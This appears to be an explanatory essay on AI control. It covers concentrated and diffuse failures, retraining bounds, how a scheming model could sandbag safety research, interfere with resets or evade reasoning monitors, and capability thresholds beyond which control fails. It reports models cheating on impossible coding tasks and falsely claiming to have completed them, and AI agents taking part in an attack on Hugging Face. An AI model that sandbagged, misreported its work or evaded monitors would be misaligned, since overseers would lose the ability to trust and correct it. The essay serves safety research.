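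A few actions can be very dangerous even though a few actions can't do much good. Stealing a computer is much easier than designing one, and a model can likewise remove people's control over a datacentre without being able to do anything very difficult. It can do the difficult work later, over many actions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model able to take over a company in a handful of steps could also solve alignment in a handful of steps, with each one carefully checked.

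How easy a breach would be depends on what the company lets its models do. Shlegeris says rogue internal deployments are probably a serious problem if AIs do a lot of research with direct access to weights, but he is less sure about other arrangements. He argues that simple safeguards would leave such a breach possible, but he doesn't measure how often an attempt would succeed.

Greenblatt allows two exceptions to the rule that concentrated failures are mostly security breaches. One is that a model might occasionally produce an output so critical that sabotaging it in a few actions would cause serious problems. He expects such outputs to be rare and easy to identify, so the company could review them more closely. This seems right for something like the final version of a safety system, but less so for research, where people may learn which result was critical only after they have relied on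 it.

His other exception is the use of AI in sensitive operations that can't wait, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots or carrying out cyberattacks in real time. He finds it plausible that AI won't be used this way, and thinks such uses will likely be a small fraction of AI use if they do occur. But a delay for review might defeat the purpose of these operations, and a small share of use can carry a large share of the risk if one failure is enough to cause great harm.

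He also acknowledges that concentration is a matter of degree. A measure designed for harm that takes three actions will often help against harm that takes three hundred.

### Few actions can leave plenty of time

Greenblatt recommends blocking suspicious actions when something very bad could happen in a few actions or in a short time. A commenter on the essay on Redwood Research's site objected that these are different conditions. For example, a model might produce one batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. The harm would come from very few actions, but the company would have plenty of time to find the problem before it trained the next model.

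The objection is correct. Shlegeris considers sabotage of a successor's alignment, for instance by corrupting its training data, the most compelling example he has heard of a catastrophe that takes few actions. However, the company would only need to check the data before using it, not block the model as it produced the data.

Extra time can partly make up for having only one bad action to find. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of recognising that a batch of data is corrupt. If ten reviewers check it and their chances are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one recognises the problem. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers with the same training and tools would tend to miss the same things, but a company with a month to spare has time to look for reviewers who work differently.

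The number of bad actions and the time left to respond are therefore separate. The fewer the bad actions, the more of the model's work the developer must review to have a good chance of seeing one. The time left determines how quickly the review must finish and whether the model has to wait for it.

The commenter's other example was code that is catastrophically insecure but rarely runs. This harm may also come long after the action, but the company may not know when. An average delay of six months would not help if the code ran tomorrow. With training data, the company decides when training begins, so it can require a final check first. A developer can rely on having time only if it controls the event that turns the bad action into harm.

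Harm can also involve many actions and still leave reviewers little time to stop it. According to Fortune, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. (OpenAI's report dates the start of the attack to 11 July.) A random 1% sample would have included about 176 of those actions, but a week-long review would have finished after the attack ended.

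## Diffuse failures: harm spread over many actions

A *diffuse failure* is serious harm that a model causes through many bad actions over a long time. Researchers also call it a low-stakes or non-concentrated failure. It can happen even in situations that Paul Christiano called *low-stakes* in 2021, where people care very little about any small number of a model's decisions and only its average behaviour over a long period matters to them. A review that takes a week is fast enough in such a situation if nothing the model does in a week can cause much harm.

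The term "low-stakes" applies to individual decisions, whose combined effect can still be large. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even then, AI systems could do enormous damage if people did not understand the individual changes.

### What retraining can guarantee

Developers normally worry that a model will behave badly in situations its training did not cover. In a low-stakes setting, they can let that happen, train the model on the new cases, and accept the harm from its mistakes in the meantime. The remaining problem is mostly telling good decisions from bad ones. Christiano proposed solving this easier case first.

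He describes the setting with three quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost. More exactly, it is the largest possible difference in expected value between two choices, assuming that the model behaves well from then on.
- k is the latency, counted here as the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it on the results of any given one.
- T is the total number of decisions.

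The goal is to keep the model's total performance within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, meaning that the shortfall is at most a constant times ρk√T.

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the developer uses the model. Ignoring the constant, it is at most ρk/√T. This table takes ρ as $1 and k as 100:

| Decisions (T) | Most the model can lose in total | Most it can lose per decision |
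|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| 100 million | $1 million | $0.01 |

At 10,000 decisions the bound guarantees nothing, because it is $1 per decision, which is the most a model can lose on each one. The bound is useful only when T is larger than k². A developer that took ten times as long to respond would need more than a million decisions before the bound guaranteed anything, and a hundred times as many decisions to guarantee any given loss per decision.

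The bound is also uninformative if one decision can lose everything at stake. Suppose $100 million is at stake across the 100 million decisions, and a single bad one could lose all of it. Then ρ is $100 million and the bound is $100 trillion, a million times the total at stake. Retraining the model after such a decision would not help, because the money would already be lost.

Christiano concedes that the guarantee has a gap even in the low-stakes case. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for *convex* problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the same bound is hard to prove for it. Christiano expects something similar to hold as long as training can find the aligned model without much difficulty, and he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that.

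His argument also starts by supposing that the developer can calculate exactly how good each decision was. He acknowledges that nobody can, since the value of some decisions stays unclear for years. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest a bound that allows for this:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of cases that the model still gets wrong after training has worked as well as it can. The loss per decision becomes ρk/√T + ρε′. If ε′ is 1%, then at 100 million decisions the model can lose one cent per decision while it is still learning and another cent through errors that training never corrects. At ten billion decisions, the loss from learning falls to a tenth of a cent per decision, but the loss from uncorrected errors is still one cent.

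Eventually, nearly all the remaining loss comes from errors that the developer's training signal misses. If these errors are random, many may do little harm. The main failure Buhl and colleagues consider is a scheming model whose errors all fall where nobody can recognise them and together form a coordinated plan. Because they have no good way to find where the training signal fails, they assume that every uncorrected error has the worst possible effect.

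### When each bad action looks like an honest mistake

Christiano's definition concerns only how many decisions it takes to do harm. Control researchers usually mean something more specific by diffuse failures. Vivek Hebbar (2025), in *Low-stakes Control*, adds that each bad action is hard to tell apart from an honest mistake. A reviewer who examines the action sees a bug or a poor argument of the kind any model might produce.

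Combining the number of actions with the clarity of the evidence gives four cases:

| | A reviewer can see that the action was deliberate | The action looks like an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actions cause the harm** | The typical concentrated failure. Review can work if it reaches the right actions in time. | Probably no defence |
| **Many actions cause the harm** | Easy to prevent by reviewing a random sample | The typical diffuse failure. Each review gives only weak evidence. |

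The review formula for concentrated failures also covers the easy case, in which each harmful action is clearly deliberate. If the harm takes 500 such actions and people review a random 2% of everything the model does, the chance that they see none of the 500 is about 1 in 24,000.

Hebbar calls the opposite corner "probably just hopeless". His example is a model that can sabotage everything with five actions, each of which looks like an ordinary bug. A random sample would probably miss all five. Reviewers who happened to find one would fix it as a routine bug and have no reason to look for the other four.

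He concentrates on the two cases between these extremes. He says a few hundred actions could be enough for a diffuse failure. Such failures are difficult to handle because a developer could catch many of the actions and still not prevent the harm.

Harm that takes thousands of obviously malicious actions is low-stakes by Christiano's definition but not by Hebbar's, even though it is the easiest of the four cases to handle. Christiano's retraining would handle it too, since the developer could recognise every bad action and train against it. Retraining and random review both fail only when the harm is spread over many actions and the evidence is unclear.

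### Sabotaged safety research

Control researchers worry most about diffuse failures in safety research. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. Each model would help people assess whether the next one is scheming.

If one of these models were scheming, it could do slightly worse work than it was capable of. In his Redwood Research essay on threats, Greenblatt writes that this might leave later models misaligned, leave the safeguards on them too weak, or directly help AIs to take over, for instance by spoiling defences against biological weapons. He worries most about the first two because he thinks the sensible way out of the danger is to hand the work on to a more capable model that is aligned, and either outcome would ruin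 that plan.

Suppose the next model has a serious flaw, and a company runs 100 independent studies that might reveal it. With an honest model doing the work, each study has a 3% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A scheming model does the work a little less well, so that each study has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is now

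0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Any single study would very probably have found nothing in either case. If the company later discovered that its new model was dangerous, an investigator could review all 100 studies without finding the one that went wrong. At the time, the company would see the result it was hoping for, since 100 studies of a model with no flaw would also find nothing.

The company might still have a better chance of finding the flaw with the scheming model than without any model. If its staff could manage only 20 studies by themselves, each with a 3% chance of finding the flaw, they would miss it 54% of the time, but they would know how little they had checked. The company with 100 studies believes it has a 5% chance of having missed a serious flaw, when the real figure is 37%, and it may deploy the new model because of that belief.

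These figures are invented, and assuming that the studies are independent understates how often even the honest model would miss the flaw. If there were a 10% chance that one shared mistake made all 100 studies miss it, the honest model would miss it 14% of the time instead of 5%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI-generated studies may share assumptions and methods, and that the agents producing them share weights and training data. They argue that companies could therefore end up with convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no model was trying to deceive them.

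#### Research that is easy or hard to check

A model has less room for this kind of sabotage when people can measure the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems working on ten alignment problems measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. On such problems, a developer can compare scores and notice poor ones. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the measurements are only proxies for how a model would behave in real use.

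Open-ended research includes choosing which experiments to run and deciding what the results mean. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, June 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, EPFL and Redwood, found that a capable model could deliberately do poor work on a hard-to-grade research task and still get high marks from a weaker model. Better grading instructions largely prevented this, but a developer might struggle to find them in practice.

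As part of his response to this problem, Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on getting models to do honest work on safety research that is easy to check. He ranks confusing conceptual work and strategic advice near the bottom of his priorities because he doesn't think his minimal plan requires models to do either well.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the hard part can be avoided. Researchers cannot directly measure whether an advanced model is aligned, because that would require observing it in situations where it could do serious harm. They therefore have to judge how much its test results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere, and combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues count both as tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

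The two views are compatible as long as people make these judgements themselves and use models only for the checkable work underneath. Bowkis and colleagues picture the early stages of automation in roughly this way. They add that even tasks that look checkable contain many small choices, such as which behaviours a test should look for and how to present the results. A model that made these choices slightly badly could still affect the human judgements that relied on them.

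### How accumulation strains the definition

The definition of control covers diffuse failures, since a strategy can consist of ten thousand small actions or one large one. But the definition is much harder to apply to them in practice.

One difficulty is that the harm becomes unrecoverable gradually, with no single action making it so. In the first month of sabotage, the company could discard the studies and redo them. Recovery would be much harder once the company had trained a new model based on those studies and given it access to important systems, and harder still once that model had done most of the research on its successor.

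The events developers use as stand-ins for unrecoverable harm don't help much either, because a model can sabotage research without causing any of them.

The best substitute is probably the date when the company decides to deploy the next model. The company controls that date, and most of the damage is easier to repair before it than after. The company could therefore treat it as the deadline for finding any sabotage, even if it can't say when the sabotage began.

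#### One caught action proves little

Counting a caught model as a success assumes that the catch is convincing evidence of scheming. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, and that a scheming model would make a serious error in 10% of studies while an honest one would do so in 5%. If reviewers examine one study and find a serious error, the developer's estimate should rise to 33%, because such errors are twice as likely from a scheming model. That may be a reason to look more closely, but nobody would shut down a company's models because of it.

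More reviews would help. If reviewers examined 200 studies and found 20 with serious errors, the estimate would rise to about 94%.

But that calculation assumes the developer knows that an honest model would have made errors in only 5% of studies. Perhaps the research was harder than expected, and an honest model would also have got 10% wrong. If the developer considers the two rates equally likely, the 20 errors in 200 studies raise its estimate only to about 33%, which is as much as a single error would have raised it if the developer had known the honest rate was 5%.

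Current models already cheat and make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 by default tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task 29% of the time. These results can be explained without scheming, so a reviewer who found a misleading claim in a piece of research could always attribute it to the model's ordinary faults, and would usually be right.

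Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed Claude Opus 4.6, draws the same distinction in the setting of a working company. *Sandbagging* is when a model frequently does worse work than it could while the work still looks ordinary. Targeted sabotage is when it takes a few well-chosen actions that would be fairly clearly misaligned if somebody saw them. Anthropic expected that catching even a small percentage of targeted sabotage attempts would probably prevent a catastrophe, because staff would then search for the rest. But the company was "not confident" that it could detect the effect of sandbagging by looking for research areas where the model did unusually badly, because those areas differ so much in difficulty.

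Anthropic relied instead on less direct evidence. Its training on a wide range of coding and machine learning tasks rewards models for doing well, and Anthropic thought this probably carried over to some extent to experimental safety research. Successive models had also improved on safety-related tasks in much the same way as on others. Anthropic rated this a weak mitigating factor. Its next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report.

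#### Worse than what?

The difficulty of defining a bad action underlies the problem of evidence. Unlike copying weights out of a company, which is bad whatever the circumstances, a mediocre experiment is bad only by comparison with the one the model could have designed. Greenblatt makes this comparison explicit by defining bad behaviour as behaviour that differs from what the model would have done if it weren't actively misaligned.

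The developer therefore has to know how well an honest model with the same abilities would have done, but it usually has no such model. OpenAI approximated one when it measured GPT-6 Astra's underperformance, using matched "capabilities" tasks as a baseline for the "safety" tasks. This method would not have worked if Astra had held back on both. It would also be hard to use in open-ended research, where a safety problem may have no close equivalent in other work.

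The comparison affects the definition of control as well as the evidence. The company with 100 studies might define its unacceptable outcome as deploying a dangerously flawed model that all the studies had cleared, and tolerate a 1% chance of this. Even with an honest research model, the studies would have a 5% chance of missing a flaw, so if the next model is very likely to have one, no safeguard against scheming can bring the risk below 1%. The research model would then not count as controlled, even if it had done the research as well as it could.

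It could instead count only the extra risk that a scheming model adds, which is 32 percentage points in this example. This isolates what the safeguards are supposed to prevent. But a model so incompetent that its honest work was no better than sabotage would add no extra risk, so it would count as perfectly controlled. A developer needs both numbers because it has to decide whether the research is good enough to rely on and whether the model is making it worse.

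Defences against diffuse failures also blur the line between control and alignment. The developer can train the model during use to take fewer bad actions, as well as limiting what it can do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it's debatable whether their argument is about control, alignment or some combination. As in control research, they assume the model is as badly misaligned as its training allows, but they rely on that training to keep its errors rare.

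This limit on the model's behaviour is only as good as the training signal. A developer can withhold a password from a model without understanding what the model would have done with it. But training a model to do honest research requires the developer to recognise honest research, and the failure was diffuse because the developer couldn't do that.

### A scale between the two kinds of failure

Concentrated and diffuse failures are the ends of a scale, and the same harm can sit at different points on it for different developers. What matters is how much of the harm a model can do before the developer learns about it and responds. If the harm takes Z bad actions, the model takes r of them a day, and the developer needs L days to respond, then that share is

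rL / Z

In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose that Z is 1,000 and the model takes 50 bad actions a day. A company that responds within two days stops the model after 100 bad actions, a tenth of Z, and retraining works much as Christiano describes. A company that takes 20 days responds after all 1,000, when the harm is complete, so it has no more chance to prevent the harm than if a single action had caused it.

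Responding to a failure includes noticing the problem, deciding what it means and changing the model. Unclear evidence makes the first two steps take longer. If a developer needs to examine 200 studies before it can draw a conclusion, and its reviewers get through ten a week, the review will take 20 weeks. A reviewer could recognize a theft of model weights in an afternoon. If the next model is due in 12 weeks, the developer will have examined only 120 of the 200 studies by then.

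The two axes of Hebbar's grid are therefore connected. When bad actions are harder to recognise, the developer takes longer to respond, so retraining can prevent the harm only if causing it takes more bad actions. Hebbar is unsure where sabotaged research belongs on the grid, because it might take thousands of poor answers or only a handful of errors in the right places. He thinks there is a good chance that it falls in the corner without a defence.

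Some reviews are also too slow for averages to mean much. Christiano's bound improves as T grows, but a company that judges research by how it holds up a year later will get only a few such judgements before it has to make important decisions. A review that took a large team many weeks would have the same problem.

Developers can try to make a failure more diffuse by limiting how much the model can do before they respond. Buhl and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in each period and gets 0.1% of them wrong, it makes about ten errors, which would be tolerable if sabotage required 50.

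The protection depends on errors not adding up from one period to the next. If they did, five periods would be enough to reach 50. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that copies of the same model might act consistently without communicating because they are the same model. The developer also has to limit errors within each period, not only over the year, because an agent that averages ten errors per period might make none in nine periods and 100 in the tenth.

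In its February report, Anthropic rated several routes to catastrophe by how often Claude Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave. Targeted sabotage would take few bad actions, and corrupting the training data of later models would take a moderate number. Quietly influencing a government's decisions would take many, because the model would have to shape what officials saw over a long series of conversations. Greenblatt expected this kind of gradual manipulation to be the side effect most likely to get past reasonable checks, though he wasn't very worried about the manipulation that would get past them.

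A single attack can also start out concentrated and become more diffuse. Anthropic thought a model trying to copy itself out of the company would begin with fairly few, highly suspicious actions, then have to keep a complicated operation going undetected. For similar reasons, Anthropic rated a lasting rogue deployment inside the company as moderate in frequency. Greenblatt classes such breaches as concentrated mainly because he counts only the few actions that remove the safety measures, while Anthropic includes the many that would follow.

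Sabotaged research begins as thousands of small actions, any one of which the developer could tolerate, and ends in a single high-stakes decision about whether to deploy the next model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most sciences can survive systematic errors because later experiments expose them. In safety research, the deployment of a misaligned model may be what exposes the error. For the small actions, ρ is tiny and k is however long the reviewers take. For the deployment decision, ρ could be everything the developer was trying to protect, and the first reliable feedback would come too late to use.

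## How capable a model can be and still be controlled

No set of safety measures can keep every possible model controlled. A developer that keeps building more capable models will eventually have one whose most dangerous strategy it can't block with measures it is willing to use. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede this in their 2024 essay for Redwood Research, but they argue that AI can do the work people most need from it before it becomes that capable.

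### Three thresholds

Their argument uses three levels of capability:

- A *very dangerous* model could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
- A *transformatively useful* model could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs if its developer made full use of it. It would probably do this by speeding up research and development by a large factor, perhaps 30.
- An *uncontrollable* model is so good at evading control techniques, or at sabotaging the tests of those techniques, that controlling it is infeasible.

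Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect developers to build models that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build any that are uncontrollable. Control is most valuable after models become very dangerous and before they become uncontrollable. Developers hardly need it for less capable models.

The first two thresholds probably lie close together. Greenblatt and Shlegeris take their examples of useful work from a list by the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky, which includes aligning stronger models, fixing security flaws, detecting dangerous AIs and helping governments enforce agreements. A model that could greatly speed up all of this would need to plan, program, reason about research and understand its own situation. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this work is about as hard as surviving independently and quickly gaining power, so a model that could do the work could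 probably do those things too.

The third threshold depends on the developer as well as the model, because control can be infeasible if it is too expensive. A company willing to spend a tenth of its resources on control could handle a more capable model than one willing to spend a hundredth. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That estimate excludes engineering work and research delays, which OpenAI also describes as significant.

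Once a model is capable enough, its developer can no longer find practical control measures that work or tell whether its existing measures are working. These two failures need not happen at the same time. A developer might still be safe without being able to confirm it, because its tests had stopped being informative.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris claim only that control could substantially reduce the risk from transformatively useful models. They don't promise very low risk, even for models below the third threshold. They think a transformatively useful model will be too capable for a developer to show a high level of safety under very conservative tests, though this might be possible for earlier models that are already somewhat dangerous. Some of the models they most want to use might therefore not count as controlled under the strict definition, for instance with a tolerance of 1%.

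### The gap between the overseers and the strongest model

Control relies on people and trusted models to check the work of an untrusted model. They can catch many of its attempts to cause harm if it is only slightly more capable than they are, but if it is far more capable, they may review a harmful action and see nothing wrong with it. This gap in capability is the main reason Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect control to fail eventually.

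When they wrote, the capability gap between a model and its overseers looked manageable. They were confident that GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, was not scheming, so a developer could have used it to check the work of a stronger successor. They say they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developer, because much weaker models would then have to oversee the same successor.

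The gap in ability between the strongest models and the human reviewers and trusted models tends to widen over time. Human reviewers' abilities stay about the same, and a developer trusts a model only because it is too weak to scheme, so trusted models can't keep improving alongside the strongest ones. A developer could narrow the gap by trusting stronger models, but it would need a different reason to trust them. In a later essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris doubts that "trusted" will be a robust enough category for developers to rely on by the time control becomes important.

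The untrusted model has disadvantages that partly make up for the gap. Under careful control, it can't tell whether an apparent opportunity to do harm is real or a test. It may have little time to think, while the people designing the safeguards can take months. It also can't easily learn by trial and error.

These disadvantages matter less if a model can do a lot of reasoning that nobody can read. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control could probably still work if some tasks required a model to do the equivalent of three months of human thinking unreadably, but not if they required 1,000 years. Shlegeris roughly estimates that a clever person who knows game theory could often work out a near-optimal attack strategy against the likely safeguards in less than an hour. He thinks control can add substantial safety against a model able to do that much hidden planning. He expects less competent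 schemers before such a model and far more powerful ones after it.

Recent models have become somewhat harder to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. He thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But he expects monitoring the reasoning alone to have little value soon, if it still has any, in the cases that matter most.

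OpenAI is responding partly by using strong models as overseers. Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its isolated systems so that staff can find the weaknesses first.

This narrows the gap in ability, but a model good enough to find weaknesses that people miss is also capable enough that it might be scheming, and it could leave some of them out of its report. The developer can fix any weakness that a team using such a model finds, but learns much less when the team finds nothing than it would from an equally skilled team that it trusted.

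### Skills far beyond any human team

The second support for the claim is that early useful models won't be what Greenblatt and Shlegeris call "qualitatively wildly superhuman" at anything that would break control. This is a very high bar. They compare the model with a team of people who have months to work and access to tools, and describe three ways in which it could be too far ahead:

- The developer uses outputs that it knows the team could not understand.
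- The model can produce outputs that look innocent but have an effect the team could not have explained.
- The model can do something the team could not do, without obviously spending a long time reasoning about it.

In most fields, a model that surpassed human experts would be harmless. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made moves that experts did not expect, without endangering anyone. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think only a few fields are problematic, mainly hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. A model far enough ahead in any of these could stop reviewers from recognising danger or persuade them not to act on it.

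Some AI control researchers don't expect the first transformatively useful models to be wildly superhuman at everything, because somewhat weaker models would already be that useful. Very many fast, cheap copies of a model about as capable as a top scientist would probably be enough to transform the world. But a model could still be wildly superhuman in just one dangerous field, by design or by accident.

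A company could deliberately train a model to do work that people can't follow. For example, it might train a general model on so much protein data that the model can give a sequence for a new medicine without explaining how it chose it. Even if early tests went well, nobody could rule out that the protein would cause terrible harm once many people had taken it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that control cannot solve this case unless the model does the task in a way people can follow. They would prefer a general model that uses a separate protein program as a scientist would, or a specialist copy that never gets an opportunity to misuse what it knows. They also think developers can probably avoid such training, because the work they most need doesn't require it.

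To illustrate how a model could accidentally develop dangerous abilities before useful ones, they imagine that the only available training text is a huge collection of messages in which people extort and manipulate each other. A model trained on it might become superhuman at extortion before it became good at science. Real training data is much more varied, and they expect ability in the dangerous fields to rise roughly in line with general ability, as long as developers don't concentrate training on those fields.

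Their evidence was that the models of early 2024 had strengths and weaknesses not wildly different from people's. They note that they had few examples, because AI had only recently become good enough at such work for a meaningful comparison. They call the chance that a model has an unexpected dangerous skill one of their main uncertainties about whether control is viable.

### What a faster model would save

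Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that skipping the merely useful models and building something much more powerful would save a developer less time than it appears to. They use a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't reduce the total time below the time taken by the other parts.

In their example, it would take 30 years of research at the normal pace to make all earlier human work on the problem obsolete. People also need three months to set up the control measures, however fast the model is. The total is

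time = setup time + (research time at normal speed / speed-up)

which gives these results:

| Speed of research | Time for the research | Total with setup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 15 years | 15 years 3 months |
| 10 times normal | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |
| 30 times normal | 1 year | 1 year 3 months |
| 300 times normal | About 5 weeks | About 4 months |
| 3,000 times normal | About 4 days | Just over 3 months |

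The model that works at 30 times normal speed saves almost 29 years. A model a hundred times faster than that would save only about one more year and might be impossible to control.

That extra year could still matter if the developer has competitors. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guess that the leading developers might be one to three years ahead of others whose AI would pose a large risk. With a three-year lead, research at about 11 times normal speed would finish in time. With a one-year lead, only nine months would remain after setup, so research would have to run at 40 times normal speed. Their model, which speeds research up 30 times, would finish three months late. A company in that position would have reason to use the riskier model.

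The example also assumes that setup takes equally long for both models. It would probably take longer for the more powerful one, which would need better safeguards, and no amount of setup would be enough if the model was uncontrollable. So the table probably overstates what a developer would gain from the faster models.

### Hacking ability in 2026

Among dangerous capabilities, models have improved most visibly at hacking. OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. A model reaches this level if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

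The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that, in tests without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to a small group of approved customers. The company says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited.

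OpenAI's Critical rating concerns what a model can do without help, whereas Greenblatt and Shlegeris's term "wildly superhuman" concerns what skilled people couldn't understand or do even with months to work. Astra's published results mostly fall short of the second standard. Human experts also find previously unknown software flaws, and they can understand the ones the models find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, assessed 81 of GPT-6 Cyber's discoveries and rated them high severity. OpenAI also sent software maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs.

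Finding 588 unknown flaws in the same time may well be beyond any human team. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris think superhuman speed and quantity are manageable as long as people can understand each step.

These results don't show that Astra is safely below their bar either. They come from a model openly doing what people asked. Control depends more on what the model could hide in work that looks ordinary, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a count of reported flaws.

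One of their reasons for optimism has clearly weakened. In 2024 they were not persuaded that a model with human-level programming skill would notice unknown flaws just from reading code during training. They could still be right about that, since GPT-6 Cyber had specialised training. But they also assumed that developers would not need to concentrate training on dangerous skills. OpenAI chose to do this because the same skills help customers defend their systems. A developer can have strong commercial reasons to train a dangerous skill even if reducing AI risk doesn't require it.

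Their suggestion of keeping a dangerous skill in a separate specialist model doesn't fully work here, because Astra itself is rated Critical. Their one fallback was to write new software that most of the company's models had never seen, so that those models could not have learned its flaws in training. They thought a company could probably afford this, but acknowledged that it would not help with hardware flaws.

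The attack on Hugging Face in July shows that models can get past the safeguards around them without coming near the third threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol took part even though it is below OpenAI's Critical level. A model is uncontrollable only if no practical measures would work, and the attack tested only the ones OpenAI had in place, so it doesn't show that those models were uncontrollable. OpenAI added more measures afterwards, restricting what models can do during research and disconnecting the machines they run on from the internet.

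Persuasion is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't rate it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved the risks from persuasion out of the framework. It handles them instead through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly address people who use a model to influence other people, whereas the greater worry for control is a model that influences its own reviewers.

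### Is danger arriving before usefulness?

OpenAI's ratings suggest that hacking ability is ahead of the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, Critical for cybersecurity but High, one level lower, for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It is the first model the company has released publicly at that level.

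The comparison is rough, because the two ratings don't use a common unit. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical one could create unprecedented ways. Neither level measures how much a model reduces the risk from its successors. The self-improvement tests also cover fairly narrow tasks, such as diagnosing failed experiments or reducing the time needed to train a small model. thezvi calls the improvement on the training task a huge jump, but thinks the tests don't give a full picture without experience of using the model.

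Evidence on the pace of research supports the same conclusion. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI, and the essay's thirtyfold speed-up would require almost five doublings. At twice the normal speed, the 30 years of research in the timing example would still take 15 years.

Security work is a partial exception, since it is on Karnofsky's list of ways to reduce risk. A model that finds hundreds of flaws and proposes repairs is already doing some of that work, using the same skill that makes it dangerous. But this hasn't sped up research on making later models safe to a similar degree.

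On present evidence, one dangerous skill, hacking, is arriving before transformative usefulness. This weakens Greenblatt and Shlegeris's claim that useful models would come before uncontrollable ones, because they expected dangerous skills to rise roughly in line with general ability. It doesn't refute the claim, since nobody has shown that an uncontrollable model exists. But if models' hacking skill continues to improve faster than their research ability, they could become uncontrollable soon after they become transformatively useful, or even before.

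### Where developers draw the line

Developers' documents set thresholds for danger but not for controllability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, the company must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The second rule fits the control argument, since a model can be dangerous while still in training. Greenblatt and Shlegeris similarly suggested repeating control evaluations throughout training, for example each time effective computing power grows fourfold, with enough margin to last until the next evaluation.

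A model can reach either level without being ruled out, though a Critical rating changes the safeguards it needs. The framework still implies a limit on capability, because the company should not continue if no safeguards would be adequate. The company judges case by case whether a model has reached that limit. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

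When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it set no capability thresholds for the abilities that most directly make a model uncontrollable. It listed "Sandbagging" and "Undermining Safeguards" among subjects for further research, for which it had not yet developed mature tests. A model could therefore have become much better at defeating OpenAI's safeguards without crossing any threshold, as long as its other dangerous abilities stayed the same.

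Models used only inside the company have been covered less than public ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted developers to commit to controlling every model that might plausibly be scheming, including those used internally, until they had an extremely solid argument that the model was aligned.

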